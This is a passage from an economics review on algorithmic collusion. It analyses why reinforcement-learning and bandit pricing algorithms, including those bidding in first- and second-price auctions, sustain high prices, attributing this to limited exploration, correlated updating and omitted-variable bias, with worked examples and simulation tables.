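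The algorithms are memoryless and myopic, and they never choose at random. All their exploration comes from optimistic initialisation, with starting estimates drawn at random between 10 and 20, above the largest possible profit of 8.

The median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 with asynchronous updating, and the lowest was 5.06. With synchronous updating, every run ended at a price of 2.13. The synchronous algorithms settled in about 105 periods, while the asynchronous ones took up to 4,600.

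In one asynchronous run, both firms ended up charging 8.89. They got there as follows.

1. At first, every price disappoints, and the algorithm moves from one to the next.
2. Often the rival is cheaper and the firm sells nothing. Each time this happens, the estimate for the firm's price falls by 10 percent. An estimate that starts at 15 drops below 3.44 after 14 such periods.
3. In period 1,119, firm 1 earned more than it expected from its price for the first time. An algorithm in this position keeps charging the same price until the rival matches or undercuts it. The rival meanwhile sells nothing, so it keeps trying other prices.
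4. By period 1,645, both firms were charging 8.89 and earning 3.44 each. This was more than either firm expected from any other price, so neither had a reason to move. From then on, only the estimate for 8.89 changed.

A firm that cut its price to 8.79 would have won the whole market and earned 6.79, almost twice what it was earning. But its estimate for 8.79 was below 3.44, and it could correct that estimate only by charging 8.79. A synchronous algorithm would have calculated the missed profit after one period and soon started undercutting.

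The process tends to stop at high prices because the firms' profit estimates start high and fall. If both firms charge 4, each earns 1, and they will keep searching as long as their estimate for any other price is above 1. If both charge 8.89, each earns 3.44, and they can stop as soon as their estimates for all other prices are below 3.44.

Asker and colleagues also proved that myopic algorithms with perfect synchronous updating can settle only at a one-shot equilibrium, while asynchronous ones can settle at any price on the list. The proof for asynchronous algorithms relies on starting estimates so low that the first price an algorithm charges may look better than all the others from the outset, which makes the result less striking. For optimistic starting values, the evidence comes from the simulations.

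The results of those simulations also hold in other markets. With differentiated products and logit demand, the median price was 8.59 under asynchronous updating and 2.53 under synchronous updating. In a Cournot market with a competitive price of 4.67 and a monopoly price of 6, asynchronous algorithms reached a median price of 5.84. Adding firms lowers prices, however. In the original market, the median fell to 2.84 with three firms, and with five firms only about 12 percent of runs ended above the competitive level.

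### What random exploration adds

If the algorithms are missing a profitable price cut, random experiments ought to help them find it. To test this, Asker and colleagues made the asynchronous algorithms choose at random with probability $k^{-1/\theta}$ in period $k$. A higher $\theta$ means more exploration. The experiments stopped after 10,000 periods, and the algorithms then continued without them until prices settled. The expected number of random moves per firm is

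$$\sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000}k^{-1/\theta},$$

which gives the second column below.

| $\theta$ | Random moves per firm | Exploration rate at the end | Median final price | Lowest final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 8.03 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.01 | 7.68 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 1,330 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 2.73 |
| 7 | 3,130 | 0.27 | 4.65 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 4,420 | 0.40 | 4.15 | 2.13 |

More exploration steadily lowered prices, which is expected if the algorithms had been missing profitable price cuts. But even after 44 random trials of each price, the median price was about twice the competitive level. Asker and colleagues concluded that experimentation is not a simple fix, especially since it reduces profit and takes computing time.

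The high prices that remain are not clear evidence against more exploration, though. At $\theta=10$, each firm was still pricing at random 40 percent of the time when the experiments ended. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimates mostly reflected its last ten or twenty trials of each price, against a rival that was also experimenting heavily. Both firms then stopped experimenting at the same moment, so each had to set prices using estimates formed while its rival was often pricing at random, which it no longer did.

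A little economic knowledge lowered prices more than random trials did. In a shorter paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave the algorithms only the information that demand does not rise with price. An algorithm that sells nothing at 5 would also have sold nothing at 8, so it can lower its estimate for 8 if that estimate is too high. If it sells one unit at 5, it would have sold at least one at 4. Neither inference requires knowing the rival's price. The median final price fell to 2.13, and the highest in 100 runs was 3.84.

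The case for too little exploration is weaker when algorithms have memory and value future profit. In a version of the market with 25 prices, asynchronous algorithms with one period of memory reached a median price of 8.75 when they were myopic and 10 when their discount factor was 0.95. Most of the increase over the competitive price therefore does not depend on the threat of punishment. But when Asker and colleagues added random exploration with $\theta=4$ for ten million periods, the forward-looking algorithms' median price fell only from 10 to 9.58. Each firm made about 237,000 random moves, nearly as many as in the main case of Calvano and colleagues. If those algorithms were still missing profitable price cuts, they had failed to find them despite extensive experimentation.

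It is also unclear how far the findings depend on optimistic initialisation. Calvano and colleagues found almost competitive prices when their own algorithms, which explore at random, had no memory. In 2023 they attributed the results of Asker and colleagues to the way the algorithms in that study explored.

### When exploration fades too fast

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, studied how quickly exploration can fade without leaving algorithms stuck cooperating. They modelled two memoryless Q-learning algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma, replacing random fluctuations with averages. In this model, the algorithms do not end up cooperating if exploration continues at a constant rate forever. But if they have come to rank cooperation first and exploration then fades too quickly, they never learn to compete.

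The two-price version of the standard market gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose two myopic algorithms both charge 1.925 and earn 0.337. Each has an estimate of 0.223 for the low price, left over from a time when the rival was charging the low price too. Undercutting would now earn 0.368. After $n$ trials of the low price, the estimate is

$$0.368-0.145\,(1-\alpha)^n.$$

At a learning rate of 0.15, this exceeds 0.337 after about ten trials. If the exploration rate is $\varepsilon$ and decays at rate $\beta$, the algorithm will randomly try the low price another $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ times on average. Starting from $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 125 trials when $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, far more than the ten needed. When $\beta=10^{-3}$, it is only half a trial, so the high price will probably last.

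This explains why algorithms that have reached high prices may stay there, but not how they got there, since the theory assumes that both algorithms at some point rank the high price first.

Abada and colleagues then simulated a Cournot market in which the algorithms had one period of memory. They let exploration fall to a final rate of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and found that the algorithms cooperated less when they explored more. Mistaken cooperation would produce this pattern, but so could genuine collusion, since frequent random moves can stop algorithms from learning to punish. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the algorithms that explored least were missing profitable deviations.

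The same study tested whether more sophisticated algorithms cooperate more, using an actor-critic method related to the one Frick used, a policy-learning method called Reinforce, and the bandit algorithm Exp3. Cooperation disappeared, so a pair of these algorithms earned less than a pair of cooperating Q-learning algorithms. But the actor-critic method consistently earned more than a Q-learning rival when the two competed. A manager who expects the rival to use Q-learning therefore has reason to choose the more sophisticated algorithm, even though both firms may earn less if both do so. Abada and colleagues suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm might be a sign of tacit collusion.

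Frick's results with neural networks showed that more sophisticated algorithms do not necessarily compete. Abada and colleagues suspect that cooperation disappeared in their study because the alternative algorithms learn a pricing policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. But Frick's methods also learn policies, so this cannot be a general explanation.

### Remedies for imperfect exploration

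Two of the same researchers had already studied the problem in electricity storage. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated battery operators whose algorithms decide when to buy and sell electricity. The algorithms observe past market prices and their own payoffs, and are instructed only to maximise profit. They quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attributed this to imperfect exploration and argued that excessive sophistication was not needed to explain it.

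If learning has gone wrong, a regulator may be able to correct it without proving that anyone colluded. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could produce socially desirable outcomes by enforcing decentralised learning, so that the algorithms do not all learn together, or by intervening while they are still learning. Early intervention would help in the two-price example above, because a few forced trials of the low price would correct the estimate, and an algorithm that has stopped exploring will not make those trials itself.

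Asker and colleagues tested whether results from training carry over to a live market, which also gives some evidence of what separate learning might do. They took asynchronous algorithms that had settled at an average price of 9.08 and paired them with algorithms from other simulation runs. With learning switched off, the average price dropped to about 4.7. With learning switched on, it was between 4.8 and 6.3 over the first 10,000 periods, depending on whether demand had changed. Separate training therefore lowered prices substantially, but they stayed above 2.57, the highest competitive price in this market.

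### When both firms experiment at once

The timing of experiments may matter as much as their number. *Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) simplifies the exploration schedule to a phase in which both firms only experiment and a later phase in which neither does. In the first phase, each firm estimates how much each price earns against a rival that is pricing at random. Those estimates poorly predict what the firm will earn once both firms choose the price that looks best, and the errors can persist because exploration has ended.

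Such errors can raise prices in the standard market. Suppose two memoryless, myopic algorithms experiment for so long that each estimate equals the average profit against a rival choosing at random among the 15 prices. The relevant estimates follow.

| Price | Estimate after the random phase | Profit if both firms charge this price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 0.313 | 0.252 |
| 1.58 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
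| 1.62 | 0.312 | 0.280 |
| 1.66 | 0.308 | 0.293 |
| 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.304 |

When the experiments end, both firms charge 1.58, the price with the highest estimated profit. The estimate is 0.314, but each firm earns only 0.266 because its rival no longer charges a higher price on average. As the estimate for 1.58 falls, both firms switch to 1.54, which also earns less than its estimate. They keep switching together until they reach 1.70. At that price they earn slightly more than estimated, and every other estimate has fallen to about 0.300 or less, so they stay. The profit gain is about 0.71.

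Either firm could earn 0.321, over 5 percent more, by going back to 1.58 alone. Neither tries it, because the last time it charged 1.58, its rival was charging 1.58 too. In real runs, random differences between the two sets of estimates would sometimes break this pattern.

The same logic implies that prices should be lower if the firms start at different times. Suppose one firm has already settled at 1.70 when the other begins to experiment. The newcomer measures what each price earns against 1.70 and correctly chooses 1.58. The first firm's profit drops from 0.304 to 0.242, below its estimates for several other prices, so it starts searching again, and its best reply to 1.58 is about 1.51.

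Lambin applies the argument to the original results of Calvano and colleagues. He reports that prices are above the competitive level even in a memoryless version of their simulation, and concludes that the apparent punishments do not cause the high prices. But the size of the effect matters, because Calvano and colleagues found only a small fraction of the profit gain without memory that they found with it.

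Their exploration also faded gradually, so an algorithm that had settled at 1.70 would have had many chances to test 1.58 while its rival stayed put. If missed price cuts were the main reason for the high prices, the algorithms should have been giving up a noticeable amount of profit, as in the example. On average, they earned only 0.2 percent less than they would have with a best reply. Simultaneous experiments may well explain how the algorithms first reached high prices, but such a small loss makes it unlikely that they stayed there by mistake.

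### Separating exploration from speed and incentives

In their 2022 working paper *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analyse the strategies that the algorithms learn. They use the two-price version of the standard market, where they can list all 256 possible pairs of strategies and identify the equilibria. The algorithms have one period of memory, a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.15. With $\beta=10^{-4}$, about 43 percent of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium that punishes price cuts, usually with both firms playing win-stay, lose-shift. In about 4 percent, both firms learned always to charge the low price. The remaining 53 percent did not end in equilibrium.

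Both firms still charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. Many of the high prices therefore came from pairs in which at least one firm could have done better. This is direct evidence of incomplete learning in an algorithm that can punish.

The working paper also explains why pairs get stuck at low prices. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below 0.292, after about 12,300 periods. To discover it from low prices, both firms must try the high price at the same time, which has probability $\varepsilon^2/4$. This is about 2 percent per period at that point, but less than 0.01 percent by period 40,000. The firms may need several such coincidences, and unlucky experiments can undo their progress.

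Slower decay gives the firms more opportunities, and the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium rises accordingly.

| Decay rate $\beta$ | Share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 16% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 46% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 54% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 55% |

These figures only partly support the case. When exploration fades quickly, almost none of the runs end in genuine collusion, so any high prices must have another cause. But longer exploration leads to more genuine collusion rather than simply restoring competition. A tenfold increase in exploration from $\beta=10^{-5}$ hardly changes the share of runs that end in genuine collusion, and about 45 percent still end in some other way.

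The working paper also argues that forcing a price cut can fail to reveal missed opportunities. In its example, firm 2 answers firm 1's price cut with a low price, and then both return to the high price, which looks like successful punishment. But firm 1 does not respond if firm 2 cuts its price, so firm 2 could profit from a cut that it has not learned to make. A test that forces only firm 1 to deviate would miss this, but the best-reply check that Calvano and colleagues used would detect it.

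The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in 2026 puts less weight on failures to learn and more on how slowly Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria. At a discount factor of 0.95, the working paper calculates, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 percent of the total value, and the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues choose at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods. This objection to slow learning is in tension with the complaint about too little exploration, because an algorithm that explores for longer is less likely to miss a profitable price cut but takes even longer to reach its eventual profits.

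Another objection is that a firm would do better with a different algorithm. The working paper tests Exp3, which picks prices at random but becomes more likely to pick those that have earned the most. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning algorithms each have a discounted profit gain of 0.49. If one firm switches to Exp3, its gain rises to 0.62 and its rival's falls to 0.26. In the market Asker and colleagues study, by contrast, a firm choosing between asynchronous and synchronous updating never does worse with the asynchronous version. Whether simple learning is attractive therefore depends on which other algorithms a firm could use.

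Exploration also explains why Exp3 beats Q-learning, but here the problem is too much exploration. Exp3 starts using what it has learned while Q-learning is still experimenting. At this discount factor, only about the first 84,500 periods matter to the firm. With $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, a Q-learning algorithm is still choosing at random 71 percent of the time at the end of them. Its gain of 0.49 against another Q-learning algorithm is almost exactly what two firms would earn by pricing at random throughout.

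## The case that rival algorithms' errors become correlated

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed that algorithms can sustain high prices even if they never stop experimenting. Each algorithm repeatedly learns that undercutting is profitable and starts doing it. But its rival soon undercuts too, which makes undercutting unprofitable, and both return to cooperation at almost the same time. High prices can therefore last for reasons other than the algorithms missing a profitable price cut.

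The algorithms have no memory, so punishment cannot explain their return to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the return to spontaneous coupling, the tendency of the two algorithms' estimates to move together.

### The game

Two players each hold 2 dollars and decide at the same time whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, even if one of them kept the 2 dollars. Investing is cooperation and corresponds to charging a high price, while keeping the money is defection and corresponds to undercutting. The table gives one player's payoff, with the value for $g=1.8$.

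| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $2g$ = 3.6 | $g$ = 1.8 |
| **Defect** | $2+g$ = 3.8 | 2 |

Defection earns $2-g$ more whatever the other player does, so both players defect in the only one-shot equilibrium. A larger $g$ makes cooperation more valuable and reduces the gain from defecting.

Each player uses Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration at a constant rate $\varepsilon$. Half of the random draws land on the player's preferred action, so a player departs from it with probability $\varepsilon/2$. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated the game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a learning rate of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and optimistic starting estimates. The players learned to defect when $g$ was low, but at higher values they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of defection.

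### How cooperation breaks down and returns

A small example shows why the spells of defection are short. Suppose two myopic players have been cooperating for some time, with $g=1.8$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.05. Both have learned that cooperation earns 3.51 on average, slightly less than 3.6 because the other player occasionally defects. Experiments with defection usually earn 3.8, so each player's estimate for defection has been climbing. Player 1's estimate has just reached 3.52, while player 2's is still 3.40. If neither makes a random move, the next four periods go as follows.

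| Period | Player 1's move | Player 2's move | Player 1's new estimates (cooperate, defect) | Player 2's new estimates (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 3.51, 3.53 | 3.42, 3.40 |
| 2 | Defect | Cooperate | 3.51, 3.55 | 3.34, 3.40 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 3.51, 3.47 | 3.34, 3.33 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.51, 3.47 | 3.36, 3.33 |

Player 1 gains from defecting for two periods. Player 2 earns only 1.8 from cooperating, so its estimate for cooperation falls until defection looks better. Once both defect, each earns 2, and each player's estimate for defection drops quickly because both now choose it every period. After one period of joint defection, cooperation looks better to both again.

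At that point, player 1's estimate for cooperation is still 3.51, which is what cooperation earned while player 2 was cooperating. Cooperating alone in period 3 would have earned 1.8, but player 1 did not try it. In effect, each player compares the 3.6 from joint cooperation with the 2 from joint defection. The correct comparison holds the other player's action fixed, and defection earns more in both cases: 3.8 against 3.6 if the other player cooperates, and 2 against 1.8 if the other player defects.

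The cycle then starts again. Player 1 needs about three more trials of defection before it prefers defection, which takes around 60 periods at one trial every 20 periods. A random defection by player 2 can make this happen sooner, because it immediately lowers player 1's estimate for cooperation by 0.09.

### The exploration threshold

More exploration weakens the cycle, because players who experiment during joint defection discover that cooperating alone earns little. To find out how much exploration it takes, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random process with a smooth one. They let the players move more and more often while shrinking each update in proportion. Chance then averages out, as it does over many coin tosses, and each estimate moves steadily at the rate of its expected update. While both players prefer cooperation, the estimates follow

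$$\frac{dQ_C}{dt}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\left[2g-\frac{\varepsilon g}{2}+\delta Q_C-Q_C\right],$$

$$\frac{dQ_D}{dt}=\alpha\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[2+g-\frac{\varepsilon g}{2}+\delta Q_C-Q_D\right].$$

Each bracket contains the average payoff from the action plus the discounted future value, minus the current estimate. The factor in front of it is the learning rate multiplied by how often the player chooses that action. When both players prefer defection, the two frequencies swap, and the payoffs become those earned against an opponent who mostly defects.

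With little exploration, the estimate for defection gains on the estimate for cooperation while the players cooperate, and loses ground while they defect. Both forces push the two estimates towards equality. In the smooth version the cycles shrink to a single balance point where the estimates are equal and the players divide their time between the two actions. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that, if both players start with the same estimates, this balance can persist only when

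$$\varepsilon<1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At or above this threshold, the players always end up defecting. Below it, the outcome depends on their starting estimates. High estimates for both actions lead to cooperation, but players who start out ranking cooperation well below defection keep defecting.

The paper's expression for the share of time in which the players prefer cooperation simplifies to

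$$\tau=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\sqrt{1-\frac{g}{g-1}\left(\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)}.$$

For $g=1.8$, the threshold is $1-\sqrt{0.2/1.8}=1-1/3\approx0.67$, and the shares are as follows.

| Exploration rate | Updates of the preferred action per update of the other | Share of time cooperation is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 90% |
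| 0.6 | 2.3 | 79% |
| Just below 0.67 | 2 | 50% |

Cooperation barely declines until exploration is close to the threshold. Players cooperate somewhat less often than they prefer to, because some of their moves are random. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, for example, each cooperates in about 70 percent of periods. The threshold is lower when defection is more tempting, at 0.42 for $g=1.5$ and 0.18 for $g=1.2$. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set the exploration rate at 0.1 or less, which is below all of these thresholds.

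The pool game is a special case because a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the other player does. In the two-price version of the standard market, a firm gains 0.031 by undercutting a high price but 0.105 by matching a low one. Solving the same equations for those profits gives a threshold of about 0.39. At an exploration rate of 0.1, both firms would prefer the high price about 98 percent of the time.

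Abada and colleagues found that players exploring at a constant rate do not end up cooperating. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, such players also never settle on cooperation permanently, but they repeatedly return to it.

The dependence on starting values may also explain why the memoryless algorithms of Calvano and colleagues earned little more than competitive profits. Their exploration rate began at 100 percent and fell slowly. In the two-action model, both players learn to defect while exploration is above the threshold, and they keep defecting after it falls below. By contrast, the simulations with the strongest coupling begin with little random exploration and optimistic estimates.

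### Why equal updating speeds remove the effect

Exploration matters in this account because it determines how often a player revises each estimate. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a player revises the estimate for its preferred action 19 times as often as the estimate for the other action, so an outdated estimate for the other action can remain through a whole spell of defection. When $g=1.8$, cooperation persists as long as the ratio of the two revision rates is above 2.

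Synchronous updating makes the speeds equal, because the player revises both estimates every period. Defection would always have earned $2-g$ more, and the discounted future value is the same for both actions. The gap between the estimates therefore follows

$$Q_D-Q_C\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)(Q_D-Q_C)+\alpha(2-g),$$

whatever the opponent does. Suppose cooperation starts a full point ahead, with $g=1.8$ and a learning rate of 0.05. The estimate for defection overtakes it after 35 periods and stays ahead. The players' estimates may still move together, but this no longer distorts the comparison between the two actions.

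Banchio and Mantegazza proved that an algorithm that updates all actions at the same speed learns the action that is best whatever the others do, provided its opponents keep trying all of their actions. The proof covers a broad class of learning algorithms and any number of opponents. It extends to games without such an action if players can reach the equilibrium by eliminating inferior actions one after another. The market of Asker and colleagues is such a game, which explains why their synchronous algorithms always competed. But in every prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can persist for a range of unequal speeds, so the effect does not depend specifically on epsilon-greedy exploration.

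Coupled players need not choose the same action either. In another simulation, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on: their own brand name, the rival's, and a neutral term. Bidding on all three was the best choice whatever the other advertiser did, and in more than half of 50 runs both learned to do so. In 18 runs they left each other's brand names alone, which doubled each advertiser's expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Experiments sometimes led one of them to bid on the other's brand name, and the other in effect retaliated by bidding on all three again. Both then earned less, but their estimates of the profit from splitting the market stayed high, and they eventually went back to splitting it.

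### First-price and second-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, observed similar cycles among bidders with many more actions. Two memoryless Q-learning algorithms repeatedly bid for an item worth 1 to each, choosing from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the loser's bid in a second-price auction. Competition should drive bids to 0.95 in either format, or to 0.90 in a second equilibrium of the first-price auction. Low bids here correspond to high prices in a product market.

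Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

Too little exploration is an obvious possible explanation for the low bids. The exploration rate started at 0.025 and fell so fast that each bidder made only about 125 random moves. Banchio and Skrzypacz therefore ran the auctions again for 100 million rounds with a constant rate of 0.001, which allows about 100,000 random moves per bidder. The first-price bidders still spent most of their time at low bids, but they moved among several levels instead of settling on one.

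Suppose both algorithms bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. Then one finds that bidding 0.35 wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other now loses every time and starts trying other bids. If it also settles on 0.35, each earns 0.325, less than the 0.35 each earned when both bid 0.30. Both then move back toward 0.30, and they may reach it at the same time.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference between the formats to how the winner behaves while the loser is searching. In a first-price auction, the winner learns to outbid its rival by a single step, because bidding more wastes money, so the two bids are still low when they meet again. In a second-price auction, a winner that bids far above its rival pays no more than one that bids slightly above it, so it has no incentive to lower its bid.

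They also tested another explanation, that random experiments find profitable bids less easily in a first-price auction. When both bids are 0.35, any higher bid is profitable in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction only higher bids below 0.65 are. Restricting experiments to the bids just above and below the current one should remove most of this difference, yet the results hardly changed. In a further test, bidders in both formats started with low bids. With enough exploration, only the second-price bidders returned to competition.

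Xu and Zhao propose a different cause. In their simulations of first-price auctions, the main obstacle to competitive bidding is experiments with bids so high that winning earns less than the current low bid does. When the discount factor is high, such an experiment can still raise a depressed estimate, because most of the update comes from the value the bidder already expects in the future. The bidders then have to unlearn the inflated estimates. But even when both bidders experimented only with their best replies, reaching the competitive outcome took more than 10,000 experiments in the first-price format, compared with about one in the second-price format. Unprofitable experiments therefore make the problem much worse but cannot be its only cause, which fits the result that bidding stayed low when experiments were local.

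Exploration also affects how low the bids go. The two bidders would earn the most together if both bid 0.05, but that bid almost never wins against a rival that bids at random, so it looks bad early on. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added bids below zero, which can never win, a bid of 0.05 won more often during the random phase, and the bidders then reached the lowest bids more often.

Feedback about the winning bid removes most of the collusion. If the seller tells bidders the lowest bid that would have won, they can update synchronously. In the example, once both bid 0.35, each can see that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so each lowers its estimate for 0.30 and has no reason to return to it. With this feedback, revenue in first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level. Google began providing this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price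 to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that it could also help algorithms with memory to collude by letting them monitor each other's bids.

First-price auctions do not always raise less revenue than second-price auctions. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that the format made almost no difference to revenue on average for Q-learning bidders with constant values. Second-price auctions raised more revenue when the bidders were contextual bandits, which use information about each auction to choose a bid. Low revenue in first-price auctions also does not prove collusion. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, bidders who maximise their return on investment pay less in the first-price format even in a competitive equilibrium.

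### How well the threshold fits simulations

The threshold formula assumes that both players start with the same estimates. In the smooth model, those estimates then stay identical, which would not happen in a real run. When Banchio and Mantegazza let the starting values differ, the model became chaotic, and tiny initial differences grew until the two paths had nothing in common. They could not prove what happens in this case, but in a simulated path the estimates for cooperation and defection were nearly equal for both players more than 90 percent of the time, much as in the symmetric case.

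The approximation also assumes that each update is vanishingly small. In the worked example, one random defection moved an estimate by 0.09, enough to reverse the ranking of the two actions. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the formula matched their simulations closely at a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Xu and Zhao then tried other settings and found a much poorer fit.

| Change in settings | Prediction | Result in simulations |
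|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate cut from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, even for $g$ close to 1 | Less cooperation for $g$ up to 1.6; it emerges only from about 1.6 |
| Discount factor cut from 0.99 to 0.01 | No change | Much less cooperation for $g$ up to 1.6 |
| Learning rate cut from 0.05 to 0.005, with exploration at 0.00001 | Closer fit to the formula | Cooperation emerges only from about $g=1.8$ |

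The last result is the strongest evidence against the approximation, which is supposed to improve as the learning rate falls. Xu and Zhao attribute this result to real players experimenting at different moments, which makes their estimates gradually drift apart. Eventually both players fall into defection, which is hard to leave. At the lower learning rate, this happened even with $g=1.87$, where defecting against a cooperator earns 3.87 and cooperating earns 3.74. The result also agrees with their proof that memoryless algorithms reach the one-shot equilibrium in the long run if exploration is rare but never stops.

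These results do not contradict the mathematics, because Banchio and Mantegazza proved only that the random process stays close to the smooth one over a fixed stretch of time. A rare run of bad luck can still end cooperation later. The simulations with the least exploration were also extremely long. At a learning rate of 0.05, they lasted a billion periods, or about 114,000 years at one decision per hour, compared with 11 years for the original 100,000 periods. The threshold is better seen as a condition for cooperation that can last a long time than as a guarantee that it will last forever. It is an unreliable guide to how cooperation varies with exploration outside the original settings.

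The mechanism has better support than the formula. If coupling sustains high prices, those prices should not last when the two firms cannot switch back to them together. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested this by varying the probability that both firms revise their prices at the same moment, in the standard market with 20 prices, memoryless algorithms and constant exploration. When the firms always revised separately, high prices largely disappeared. The exception was that very frequent exploration raised average prices, simply because many of the 20 prices are high.

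In a second experiment with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues changed the timing of price revisions halfway through a run. For the first 100,000 revisions, the firms always moved together, and they alternated between high and low prices as the theory predicts. After the change, a firm that returned to the high price did so while its rival's low price was still in force, so it earned little and went back to the low price. The estimates fell steadily, and both firms ended up charging the low price most of the time. The learning rule and the exploration rate had not changed, so the timing must have been responsible. Sellers in a shop or on a website can revise their prices at different times, but an auction collects all bids for an item together, so the bidders move at the same time.

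## The case that correlated price experiments raise prices

Many pricing systems test prices, record what each one earned or sold, and treat whatever rivals do as noise. A firm without competitors could find its best price this way. When several firms experiment at once, the outcome depends on whether their experiments are correlated. If they tend to test high prices at the same time, each may conclude that customers hardly react to price.

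Lambin's simultaneous experiments and Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling are versions of this problem in Q-learning. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, found it among bandit algorithms that never stop exploring. More recent work finds it among firms that estimate a demand curve and then use it to set prices. If this account is right, more experiments will not lower prices as long as the firms' experiments are correlated.

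### How ignoring a rival's price distorts estimated demand

Hansen and colleagues used a market with two firms, no costs and linear demand. Firm 1 sells

$$d_1=0.48-0.9\,p_1+0.6\,p_2,$$

and firm 2's demand mirrors it. The one-shot equilibrium price is 0.40, at which each firm earns 0.144. The monopoly price is 0.80, at which each earns 0.192.

Suppose firm 1 tests prices of 0.35 and 0.45 and fits a straight line to its sales. The line depends on what firm 2 does during the tests.

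| Firm 2's price | Sales at 0.35 | Sales at 0.45 | Estimated slope | Price that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.40 | 0.405 | 0.315 | −0.9 | 0.40 |
| Always equals firm 1's price | 0.375 | 0.345 | −0.3 | 0.80 |

When firm 2 makes the same price changes, firm 1 loses few customers by raising its price, because the alternative has become more expensive too. Firm 1 attributes the small loss to loyal customers, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias, and doubles its price. The line correctly describes what happens when the prices change together, but firm 1 uses it to predict what happens when only its own price changes.

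Most cases lie between these two. Write demand as $\alpha-\beta p_1+\gamma p_2$, and let

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{Cov}(p_1,p_2)}{\text{Var}(p_1)}$$

measure how much firm 2's price tends to rise when firm 1's price rises by one unit. If firm 1 leaves out $p_2$, its estimated slope is $-(\beta-\gamma\lambda)$ instead of $-\beta$, and its estimated intercept is $\alpha+\gamma(\bar p_2-\lambda\bar p_1)$, where the bars denote averages. The price that looks best is the intercept divided by twice the size of the slope. If both firms do this and settle at a common price, that price is

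$$p=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta-\gamma(1+\lambda)}.$$

This is the one-shot price when $\lambda=0$ and the monopoly price when $\lambda=1$. Hansen and colleagues derive these two cases in their appendix. The formula gives the following prices for their market.

| $\lambda$ | Estimated slope | Price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.20 | 0.32 | −0.44 |
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
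| 0.75 | −0.45 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 1 |

Ignoring the rival is therefore harmless in the long run if the two firms' prices are unrelated. The formula takes $\lambda$ as given, but in practice $\lambda$ depends on how the firms explore.

### Bandits that experiment in step

Hansen and colleagues had both firms use a tuned version of the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB gives a bonus to prices it has rarely tried, and the tuned version also accounts for the variability of profits and drops clearly inferior prices. Each firm chose from 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00 and saw only its own profit plus a random error. Each run lasted 2 million periods, and the researchers recorded prices in the last 1,000. They repeated each setting 500 times.

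| Largest error in observed profit | Median price, two firms | Median price, one owner of both products | Runs with the two firms' prices within one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 3% |
| ±2.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 7% |
| ±1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 54% |
| ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 69% |

The two firms priced almost like a monopolist when there was little noise. Even the smallest error in the table is about half the profit a firm earns at the monopoly price, so the result does not require nearly perfect observation.

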